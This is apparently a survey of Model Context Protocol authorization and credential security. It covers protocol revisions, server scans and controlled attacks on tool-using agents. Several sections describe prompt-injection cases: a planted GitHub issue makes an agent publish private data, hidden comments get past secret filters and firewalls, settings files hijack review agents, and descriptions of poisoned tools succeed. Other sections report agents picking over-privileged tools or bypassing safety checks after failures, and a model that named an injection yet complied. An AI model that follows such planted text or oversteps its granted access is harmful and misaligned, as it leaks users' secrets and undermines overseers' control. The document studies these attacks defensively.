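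A hostile server can attack an agent through the address of the sign-in page, which the agent opens in a browser. The address may really be a piece of script, or it may hide commands that run when an agent opens its browser through the operating system's command line. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a critical flaw of the second kind in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote tool servers. The flaw let a malicious server run any command on the user's machine, and the paper puts the number of affected developer environments in the hundreds of thousands. The rules require agents to accept only ordinary web addresses for sign-in and forbid them from using the command line to open those addresses.

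### Look-alike and altered tool servers

Issuer checks establish which authorization server an agent is dealing with, but MCP has no equivalent for the tool server. Shen and colleagues note that the protocol does not require a tool server to prove its identity cryptographically or to guarantee that its contents are unchanged, so the agent trusts whatever is at a given web address or file path. An encrypted connection confirms that the server controls its domain name, but an attacker can pass that check with a similar domain name. Since July 2026, servers should state their name in each result, but they choose that name themselves.

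An attacker can publish a tool server under nearly the same name as a popular one, or offer a useful tool, wait for people to adopt it and then change what it does. Developers call the second attack a rug pull. Changing a tool's description matters as much as changing its code, because the model reads descriptions to choose its tools, and an attacker can put instructions in them.

Audience rules limit the damage from connecting an agent to the wrong server, but they do not prevent the mistake. If an employee connects the sales agent to a look-alike customer-record server, the agent correctly obtains a token for the look-alike, which cannot use that token at the genuine server. The look-alike still receives whatever the agent sends it, such as customers' names and the text of queries. If the agent uses a static key copied from a settings file, no audience restriction applies and the look-alike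 gets the key.

An agent that uses one-click installation for a tool server that runs on the user's machine must show the exact command and get approval, and it should limit the server's access to files and the network. Approval at installation does not cover later updates. Shen and colleagues propose signed tool descriptions, packages identified by a fingerprint of their contents, and authentication of both sides of a connection, none of which MCP requires. A signature would expose a change that someone made without the publisher's key, but a publisher who turns malicious can sign the malicious version.

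### How the rules developed

According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), authentication and authorization were at first not part of MCP's core, and agents and tool servers could agree on their own methods. MCP has been revised four times since then.

| Version | Main changes to authorization | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; custom methods allowed | None |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for web connections; PKCE compulsory; the tool server may issue its own tokens | Access without any agreed check |
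| June 2025 | Separate authorization server; resource indicators; audience checks; ban on passthrough; consent for each client | Token replay and the proxy attack |
| November 2025 | Client IDs that are web addresses; the agent stops if the authorization server does not advertise PKCE; scopes requested step by step | Unknown clients, stolen codes, broad tokens |
| July 2026 | Issuer comparison; client credentials tied to their issuer; dynamic registration deprecated; sessions removed | Mix-up attacks and misdirected secrets |

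The March 2025 Model Context Protocol rules described the arrangement that the proxy attack exploits, in which a tool server sends users to an outside login service, collects a token there and issues its own token in exchange. The rules required developers to validate return addresses, store the outside credentials securely and consider the implications of chaining tokens, but did not mention consent for each client. A proxy could have met all of those requirements and still let the attacker in, because the attacker's return address was properly registered. The rules also did not cover whether agents should name the server they wanted a token for.

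The June revision of the Model Context Protocol closed both gaps three months later. Resource indicators are meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The other large change was that tool servers would no longer issue tokens or handle sign-in, according to Parecki (2025), who co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft. A tool server that only validates tokens gives developers far fewer chances to make mistakes.

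The November revision changed how clients register. In an open ecosystem, an agent often connects to an authorization server that has no record of it. The recommended solution had been dynamic registration, in which any program can register itself. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) instead recommended client IDs that are web addresses, and kept dynamic registration for backward compatibility. The change made a client's claimed maker easier to verify, but it introduced the risk of impersonation on the user's own machine. It also requires authorization servers to fetch addresses supplied by unknown clients, so they too are now vulnerable to request forgery.

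The July 2026 version of MCP added the issuer rules. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization and notes that none is a new idea, since OAuth deployments have needed such checks for years. Tabata thinks they are meant to make explicit which authority each program relies on. This fits MCP's history between 2024 and 2026, when its maintainers mostly added known OAuth protections one after another, rather than discovering new kinds of attack, while developers were already building on the earlier versions.

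Those developers do not have to change immediately, because dynamic registration, one of the four conditions for the proxy attack, is deprecated but must remain available for at least twelve months. When the July version appeared, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, and Anthropic was still adding support for the new version to its own products. An employee's agent may therefore follow the July rules while the tool server it calls dates from the spring of 2025.

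### What remains optional

Authorization itself is still optional, and the issuer and consent rules, like those on audience, do not reach a local tool server that takes its key from its settings. Among servers that do use OAuth, several protections are recommendations:

- Authorization servers should name themselves in their responses.
- Agents should refuse private addresses in metadata.
- Tool servers should tell agents which scopes a request needs.

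Access tokens may still be bearer tokens, so the audience rule limits where a thief can use a stolen one but does not prevent its use there.

The March 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol mentioned the client credentials grant, the flow closest to a shared service account, as one that a tool server might support. The documentation now lists it as an optional extension to the core protocol, along with another that lets a company's identity provider control access centrally. A company whose agents work overnight without a user therefore has to find a tool server and an authorization server that both support the client credentials extension, or go back to a static key.

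### Frequency and compliance

Reading a protocol can establish that an attack is possible, but not how often the conditions for it occur. For example, the specification doesn't show how many proxies combine a fixed client ID with open registration and no consent page of their own. Dissanayaka describes audience confusion as the most common exploit in production but gives no count. Shen and colleagues went further than most analysts in tying their list of threats to events. They drew up a large pool of possible threats from the protocol, merged the duplicates, and kept the 38 for which they found documented evidence in vulnerability records, security advisories, published demonstrations or public registries of tool servers. Because a laboratory demonstration was enough for inclusion, the list shows only that somebody has carried out each attack, perhaps just once and against their own test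 system.

Compliance is just as hard to judge from the text. Some of it is visible from outside, because an authorization server's public metadata shows whether it supports PKCE and sends its issuer name. A missing audience check is invisible in normal use, since well-behaved agents send the right token and get the right answer whether or not the server checks the audience. The company with five agents could test for this by sending each of its own tool servers a valid token that the login service issued for a different one. Any server that replies with data is not checking the audience.

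## Controlled attacks on tool-using agents

Researchers have also attacked working agents, usually using their own accounts, repositories and secrets. Such an attack can end in a leak, in which the attacker obtains the credential and can use it without the agent. This would happen if an outsider copied the sales agent's key from a settings file. An attack can also end in misuse, in which the agent uses the credential on the attacker's behalf without revealing it. For example, instructions in a customer's record could lead the sales agent to email the customer list to a stranger.

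### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates misuse of the official tool server for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. The test user had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to a whole GitHub account, which held one public repository, a Pacman game, and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent.

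The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions and fetched data from the private repositories. It published the data in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The text included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server acts with the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent could read whatever the user could. The server had no bug in the usual sense. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the result to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The agent was a confused deputy because it had permission to read the private repositories and the stranger who wrote the issue did not.

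*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares the access such an agent has with the access it needs. A classic GitHub token with the general repository scope gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, for use on all of the user's repositories. The agent needs only two read-only tools, on a single repository, to summarize that repository's open issues. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might concern another repository. Users who must create a new token each time have a strong reason to create a broad one instead.

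Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. It quotes no reply from GitHub. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, monitoring its calls, and enforcing rules outside the model, such as allowing only one repository per session. That rule would have prevented the demonstrated attack, but it would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software for enforcing such rules.

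Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests that a harmful request would arrive among many that users routinely approve, though it doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

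### Coding agents that run beside a repository's secrets

Many repositories use GitHub Actions to run automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in the repository. Some workflows now start an agent that reviews each pull request or sorts new issues. The agent reads text from strangers, and the machine it runs on often holds a token for the repository and a key for the language model.

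In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published an attack on such agents, which Guan named Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against three products:

- Claude Code Security Review, from Anthropic, ran commands because of a crafted pull request title and disclosed credentials in its findings or the job's log.
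- Gemini CLI Action, from Google, disclosed a complete API key after reading a crafted issue and its comments.
- GitHub Copilot Agent followed instructions in a hidden comment and got past GitHub's filtering of secrets and its network firewall.

The first two products started automatically when the attacker's text arrived, but Copilot started only after a maintainer assigned it the issue. All three agents sent the secrets out through GitHub itself, which a workflow has to be able to reach.

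All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one command. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but objected that the review agent still had more tools than a review requires. Google's agent also kept the same tools. The fixes addressed particular payloads, and the agents still read untrusted text on the machines that held the secrets.

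Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, then looked for the same weakness on a large scale. Their program, JAW, works in stages:

1. It finds a path by which an outsider's text can start the agent, and works out what the text must contain to do so.
2. It runs a copy of the workflow and records how the text reaches the model, including any warning that the text is untrusted.
3. It tests which tools and commands the agent can really use.
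4. It has a language model write and revise an attack until a planted secret appears where an outsider could read it.

JAW found that an attacker could hijack 4,174 (3.7%) of 112,568 workflows from active public repositories. The rate is probably higher among workflows that include an agent, since the researchers did not limit their sample to these. The vulnerable workflows relied on only 15 widely used components, so a few fixes could protect many repositories. One affected repository was MCP's own collection of tool servers. JAW also hijacked eight of 9,154 public templates on the automation platform n8n.

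The researchers used private copies of the projects and fake secrets, so they took nothing from the real projects. When they wrote the paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations. One fix was for Google's agent. Its developers had allowed only a short list of commands and had removed the model key from their environment, but the agent's own process still held the key, and one of the permitted file-reading commands could read it there.

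In a smaller comparison, JAW got past every defence in all nine combinations of workflow and model, after an average of two to six revisions. Without its test of the available tools, it failed in four of the nine combinations. So knowing what an agent can do helps an attacker considerably, and much of that information is public when the workflow is public. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest, so the number of revisions may not apply to current ones.

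Limiting who can start the agent would stop many of these attacks. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that only 21 of 1,033 reusable AI components explicitly check who made the request, although the surrounding workflow can do so instead. Fendley and colleagues also describe how an attacker can get around a maintainer's approval by hiding instructions in text that a web page doesn't display, or by posting harmless text and replacing it after the maintainer has looked at it.

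### Instructions that arrive as settings

Newer models have become better at refusing instructions in a pull request's description. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that instead uses the files in which a repository's owner tells a coding agent how to behave. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request. In the workflows they tested, GitHub places the proposed files on the agent's machine, and the agent loads the outsider's file as the owner's instructions before the review begins.

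The researchers tested eleven attacks on agents from four providers, running real workflows in temporary repositories that they owned. Every provider's agent failed against at least one serious attack. Of nine models, seven followed both attacks delivered through a settings file, but most of those seven refused the attacks delivered through a description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of these attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both settings-file attacks. A company therefore cannot assume that a newer model will resist settings-file attacks.

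In one pair of tests, an instruction to disclose the Gemini key failed in all five runs with each of three models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five runs when it was in a settings file.

Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and published after the agreed waiting period. They warn that any of their results may be out of date, because the vendors could have changed their products since. They also note that vendors cannot simply stop trusting these files, because agents need some way to receive the owner's instructions. Vendors can refuse to load the files from an outsider's pull request, but the list of files an agent trusts grows as vendors add features.

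### One token at a hosting company

An attacker can get the credentials that agents use without manipulating an agent. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a security company, found a flaw in Smithery, which hosts tool servers that other developers write. A developer submits code with a settings file that specifies which folder to build from, and Smithery builds and runs the server. Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the developer's code. GitGuardian specified the folder above the code and obtained the contents of the home directory on Smithery's build machine.

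One file there contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers. The build machine needed the token to store finished packages. Fly.io used the same kind of token for storing packages and controlling machines, and this one allowed both. It gave access to a Fly.io organization with 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers, and GitGuardian confirmed that the token could be used to run commands on them.

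To show the risk to Smithery's customers, GitGuardian recorded the traffic arriving at one hosted server and found a client's key for another service, Brave, in a request. An intruder could have done the same at the other servers and collected keys to hundreds of services from thousands of clients. GitGuardian did not do this, so those figures are estimates of an attack's possible reach.

Smithery acknowledged the report on 13 June, the day it arrived. It replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw the next day, then finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw. The repair closed this route to the token, but a token with fewer permissions would have limited the damage however it was stolen. If the token had only been able to store packages, an intruder might still have tampered with them, but could not have used it to run commands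 on the hosted servers.

### Defences against leaks and against misuse

The two kinds of failure often occur in the same attack. In Comment and Control, the agent misused a tool, such as a command or a comment function, and this leaked a key. The defence depends on where the credential ends up. An attacker who has the key can work from another machine at any time and ignore every rule in the agent's software, whereas one who can only steer the agent has to work through its tools, while it is running, under whatever rules the company has put around it.

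| Measure | An outsider has copied the credential | The agent misuses the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the credential where the agent's tools cannot read it | Would have prevented the copying | No effect |
| Sender-constrained token | The copy fails without the secret key | No effect |
| Short lifetime | The copy soon expires | Little effect, because the agent can get a new token |
| Fewer permissions | The thief can do less | The agent can do less |
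| Rules on the agent's tool calls | No effect if the thief calls the service directly | Can block the call |
| A person's approval of each call | No effect if the thief calls the service directly | Works if the person notices the problem |

Only the reduction in permissions works in both columns. Separate accounts bring that reduction, whereas hardware that protects a shared key only prevents copying.

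*Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping each agent's keys in secure hardware and tying every access token to them, so that code on the same machine cannot copy a usable credential. This does not stop an attacker from planting instructions in text the agent reads and so making it misuse the services it is permitted to use. The design therefore also sets a signed limit on the agent's actions and requires a person to approve risky ones. Nobody has fully built it.

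Nine of the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tested arrived through pull requests. Four stole a credential, four corrupted the agent's review, and one ran up the owner's bill for the language model. A setting that stops GitHub's software from saving the repository token to disk prevented three of the four thefts and did not interfere with any of five ordinary review tasks. Restricting the agent's commands prevented all four thefts but interfered with one of the five tasks. Neither measure prevented any of the four attacks on the review.

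In those four attacks, the stranger's text told the agent that certain security checks were outside its responsibilities. The agent then approved code with a deliberate flaw, although Claude flagged the same flaw without that text. The agent leaked no secrets and ran no suspicious commands, so a company that watched only for stolen credentials would have seen a normal review. Removing the agent's permission to merge code keeps it from acting on a bad review, but a person who trusts the review may still merge the code.

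An agent can also leak a credential by showing it to someone. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes a test by Okta, a company that sells login software. Its researchers set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it full access to a computer. They then played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account through which the user controlled the agent. They got the agent to display an OAuth token on the computer's screen, reset the agent so that it had no record of what it had done, and had it send them a screenshot. The agent's caution depended on the conversation, which the attacker could erase. However, this attacker already controlled the user's own channel, which is a much stronger position than that of a stranger who posts an issue.

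### Poisoned, shadowed and altered tool descriptions

The attacks above planted instructions in data or settings. In tool poisoning, the attacker plants them in a tool's description instead. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automates the implicit form, in which the agent never has to use the poisoned tool because that tool's description steers the model into misusing a legitimate, more powerful one. At the company with five agents, for example, the description of a currency converter from another server could influence how the operations agent used the genuine database tool.

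Tool shadowing means registering a tool whose name or description makes the model prefer it to a genuine tool. Besides using a look-alike name, Shen and colleagues list methods such as filling the description with common search terms or telling the model always to use this tool first. Having the same tool name on two servers can also cause confusion. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the risk of rug pulls, in which a tool's description changes after approval, to MCP having no way to tie an approval to one fixed version of the description.

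The largest figures come from tests of poisoned tool descriptions. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real tool servers and 353 real tools. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the 20 agent configurations tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. The highest attack success rate that *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites from MCPTox is 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The explanation at the time was that more capable models followed instructions more faithfully, including the attacker's.

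Newer results don't fit that explanation. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026) tested twelve frameworks for building agents and actually ran the tools. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests overall, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in eight of 530 tests, and in 223 it explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description. A company could therefore change its risk more than a hundredfold by replacing one model with another, without changing any permissions.

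The overall rate also combines outcomes of different severity, and "attack success" here usually means that the agent made a call it should not have made. In 64.9% of the 2,113 successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0%, the researchers confirmed that it had contacted the attacker's address, and in the remaining 12.1% they verified that a secret had left. At the overall rate, 2,113 successes correspond to about 9,200 tests, so verified theft occurred in about 2.8% of all tests. The true rate of theft could be higher, because some thefts may have gone unconfirmed.

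In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. The frameworks did not compensate for the weaker models either. An inspection of their code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the twelve.

Attacks that depend on persuading the model have weakened more than those that exploit the protocol. Better judgement in a model helps little when the protocol gives it no information to judge by. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested eight attacks on WebMCP, a related proposal through which web pages offer tools to agents, and compared two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Two attacks that relied only on a tool being present succeeded in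 100% of trials with the older models, and in 94% and 100% with the newer ones. Among five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, average success fell by 13 to 18 percentage points in three and stayed the same in two.

Fewer figures exist for shadowed and altered tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* compares three earlier works, of which only one covers shadowing and only one partly covers changes after approval. An altered description is a poisoned description introduced after approval, so the poisoning rates should apply roughly if the agent's software loads the new text without asking the user again. Those rates don't measure how often software skips that second approval.

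An older comparison suggests that connecting several tool servers to one agent in itself affects the agent's exposure to attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 847 scenarios run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% of the time when tools were connected another way. These models are several generations old and the result applies only to the configurations tested, so the difference is more informative than either rate.

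### What a success rate measures

An attack's success rate depends on the combination of model, agent software, tools and wording, and studies vary different parts of that combination. *COPEX* (2026) changes only the model, so any difference in results must come from the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tries the same attacks in seven agent applications, with the same model in all but one, and attributes the differences in results to each application's security features. Both approaches are useful, but their success rates are not directly comparable.

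The scoring can also mislead. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how the outcome of a fully reproducible test can still depend partly on how researchers labelled a case. For example, if researchers labelled a tool malicious and counted every call to it as a successful attack, they would count harmless calls too. Fendley and colleagues avoided this by checking whether a planted secret reached the attacker.

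Many benchmarks simulate the tools, and Isbarov and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They ran 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked on real GitHub workflows, through three well-known simulators. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 working routes and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every route would fail, so they missed all 14 but were still right in 79.7% of cases. None of the three was built to imitate GitHub's machines, where stored credentials and network restrictions determined whether an attack worked.

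Live tests can also mislead. In one experiment, an attack succeeded in all five runs when researchers launched it from the repository owner's account. When they used an outsider's account, the workflow never started because it needed a piece of information that GitHub omits for outside contributions. A simulator would probably have reported a serious flaw.

Five runs also reveal little about how often an attack succeeds. An attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43.4%, by the researchers' own 95% interval. Since an attacker can usually try again, a company shouldn't treat five failures as evidence of safety. One success, however, is enough to show that an attack is possible under the tested conditions.

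### Agents that use more power than they need

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. In one example, a user asks about a calendar entry, and the agent can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can access the whole workspace, including email and files.

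They built 544 such scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. In each, the agent could choose among three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human experts then removed doubtful cases. The researchers sometimes made the low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. They counted the agent's behaviour as over-privileged if it used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an untried low-privilege one.

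Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. Two small open-weight models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were most likely to take administrator powers or bypass a safety check, and least likely to extend an action to more users or systems.

Temporary failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. These 53 cases are 9.7% of the total, and a test in which every tool works would have missed most of them. For the company with five agents, an outage at the ticket service could lead the support agent to try the database tool, if the shared account allows it.

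The simulation makes some of this behaviour look worse than it might be in practice. Each weaker tool could do the job, but an agent that has seen two of them fail cannot be sure of that, and an engineer might also try a different method after two failures. The tools were synthetic and the models date from early 2026 or before, so the ranking of the models may be more reliable than the exact rates.

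Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models the labels mainly delayed that use until the weaker tools had failed. If the account had lacked the higher permissions, the call would have failed whatever the model chose.

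## Scans and surveys of credentials in use

Controlled attacks show that a particular agent can fail, but not how many of the tool servers now running would let an attacker in. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to count them. They queried FOFA and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected machines, for traces that MCP leaves in a server's responses. They then sent each of the 28,715 candidate addresses the message an agent uses to open an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied properly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found that all but one were tool servers.

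Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no credential, 2,312 (29%) accepted a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Anyone who finds the address of an open server can list and call its tools. Most of these servers probably held little worth taking, since the random sample that the researchers examined consisted mainly of tests and demonstrations. One server, however, was connected to a company's customer records. Its owners meant it for internal use and mistakenly left out any check on callers, so anyone on the internet could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

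The percentages are based on addresses, not organizations, so a vendor that runs the same server at fifty addresses may be counted fifty times. The researchers removed duplicates by address and port, but when they examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, they found that 387 duplicated others. The figures cover only the credential that an agent presents to the tool server, not the one that the tool server uses with the system behind it. They also don't show how many agents hold the same static key.

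### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the OAuth servers implemented the standard. They could test only servers that let them register a client automatically and complete a sign-in, and few of the 2,428 did.

| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| (All servers that use OAuth) | | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise automatic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
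| Duplicated another server | 387 | 731 |
| Required no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
| Advertised a registration address that did not work | 50 | 649 |
| Failed to connect or run | 207 | 442 |
| Had strict company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Returned a response without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

The 119 remaining servers are 4.9% of those that use OAuth. They are not a random sample, because they let unknown programs register and members of the public sign in. The sample excludes the 316 servers behind company access controls, whose operators had presumably thought harder about security than most.

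The researchers connected to each remaining server with Copilot in the code editor VS Code and recorded the traffic. Their program searched the traffic for flaws, then sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. The researchers checked its 379 alerts by hand, confirming 325 and rejecting 54. They found at least one flaw in every server. The list below gives the number of servers affected by each category of flaw.

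| Category | Flaws | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | The server accepts any return address from an unknown client (114), or a client ID that nobody registered (12) | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environment | The server accepts sign-ins without PKCE or with a weak form of it (81), or its consent page omits the return address (72) | 102 (85.7%) |
| Delegated authorization | The server requires PKCE from the agent but does not use it with the outside service (12), or it takes a return address from a value that an attacker can alter (7) | 18 (15.1%) |
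| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The server accepts return addresses that differ from the registered one (28), accepts a one-time code twice (6), or protects the sign-in with a missing or predictable value (3) | 34 (28.6%) |

The nine counts add up to 335, not 325, so at least one of the paper's numbers is slightly off. The difference is too small to matter.

Zhou and colleagues included only servers that advertised an address for open registration in their sample of 1,118, so their finding that 96.6% had registration flaws applies only to such servers. They also cite the fact that all 1,118 advertised an address as a sign that developers choose this method by default, but the selection rule guaranteed that result. A better measure of how common the method is would be the share of all the OAuth servers that advertised an address, which was 46%.

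It is also debatable whether accepting any return address is a flaw. Automatic registration is meant to admit unknown agents, and an attacker still needs a user to approve the request, so the consent page is the main protection. On 72 of the 119 servers, that page didn't show where the code would go. Since 114 servers accepted any address, at least 67 (56% of the sample) must have had both problems. That is a better estimate than the 96.6% of how many exposed their users to this attack.

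Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They reported their findings to the vendors and obtained nine CVE identifiers (public reference numbers for software flaws), seven of them for unrestricted return addresses. One affected server lets coding agents read a company's error-monitoring data, and another lets them manage databases.

### Another scan, and a much higher figure

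Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports that 91.8% of 414 tested tool servers lacked OAuth. Padilla, an independent security researcher, collected candidate servers from eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, software registries and public web certificate logs. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla's program confirmed 640 distinct tool servers, and a second program tested 414 of them.

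The 380 servers without OAuth include those that require a static token or an API key, so not all of them are open. In one run only, Padilla counted the servers that needed no credential, and found 106 of 464, or 22.8%. The paper's discussion nevertheless refers to a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". Padilla says that some of the static tokens were empty or easy to guess, which makes them no better than no token, but does not say how many.

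The method also raised the 91.8% figure, because Padilla excluded any server that answered the opening message with an authentication error. An MCP server that follows the OAuth rules is supposed to reject an agent without a token, so the servers most likely to use OAuth properly were also the most likely to be excluded.

The population changes quickly too. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some had probably closed for good, and others may have been running on developers' laptops that were offline at the time.

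Padilla went further than Zhou and colleagues by calling the tools, and filed 68 vulnerability reports. One described a server-side request forgery that could expose the machine's service account. A document-processing server had a tool that fetched any web address a caller supplied, and Padilla gave it the address of the cloud metadata service. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service. The delay is the only evidence, because Padilla did not retrieve any credentials.

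The paper also counts 687 tools (not servers) that appear to run shell commands without authentication, based largely on the tools' names and descriptions. Padilla worked alone and hasn't yet measured how often the test programs raise false alarms, so the 68 hand-checked reports are more reliable than the automatic counts.

### Keys that tool servers need

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, October 2025) examined the credentials that tool servers need. Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells security for non-human accounts. The Astrix team downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model decide whether each repository was a real tool server and what credentials it needed. About 30% were not real servers.

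According to this analysis, 88% of the servers needed credentials. Around 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model classified another 26.4% as "unknown", and Skverer admits that it probably had trouble telling the types apart. Depending on what the unknown servers use, the share with static credentials could be from 53% to 79%, and the share with OAuth from 8.5% to 35%. Static credentials would be more common even if all the unknown servers used OAuth.

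Developers have several reasons for this. Some of the first sample servers for MCP used personal tokens or a plain database password, and other developers copied the pattern. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) adds that many outside services do not support OAuth. Many of the servers in Skverer's sample also run on the user's machine, where MCP recommends taking credentials from the environment. Among servers that use API keys, 79% read them from the environment.

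Astrix released a free program with the study that fetches a tool server's key from a vault when the server starts, so the key no longer sits in a settings file. Skverer acknowledges that the key still grants access just as broad as before and lasts just as long.

The three studies give figures for OAuth that look comparable but are not.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla | Skverer |
|---|---|---|---|
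| Published | May 2026 | August 2026 | October 2025 |
| Servers examined | 7,973 remote servers found through two search engines | 414 remote servers that answered without a login | Real servers among 5,205 public code repositories |
| Credential counted | The one an agent shows to the tool server | The one an agent shows to the tool server | The one the tool server needs for its work |
| OAuth | 30.45% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
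| No credential | 40.55% | 22.8% (of 464 in one run) | About 12% |

Padilla and Skverer report nearly the same share for OAuth, but this is a coincidence, because they measured different credentials on different servers. The two scans of remote servers did measure the same thing. Zhou and colleagues found that 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth, while Padilla found 91.8%. The gap is more likely to come from Padilla's exclusion of servers that demanded a login than from the scan dates. The dates cannot explain it, because MCP's rules on OAuth became stricter over the period, yet the later scan found less of it. The figures from Zhou and colleagues are therefore the better guide to remote servers in general.

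A tool server can require OAuth from every agent and then do all its work with one static key. It would count as secure in a scan from outside but as insecure in a study of its documentation. Nobody has measured this combination, though it is what a company would learn most from. The tool servers in the company with five agents could easily work this way.

### Keys in public files

GitGuardian, whose researchers found the flaw at Smithery, also searches every public code change on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens. It counted 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). MCP configuration files contained 24,008 distinct secrets, less than 0.1% of the total. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of these, or 8.8%, worked when it found them.

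The true share of working secrets is probably higher. GitGuardian can confirm a secret only if it has built an automatic check for that service, and it has none for 46% of the leaked secrets it rates as critical. The rest of the 24,008 may be expired or may open a private system that GitGuardian cannot test. Its filter already tries to remove dummy values.

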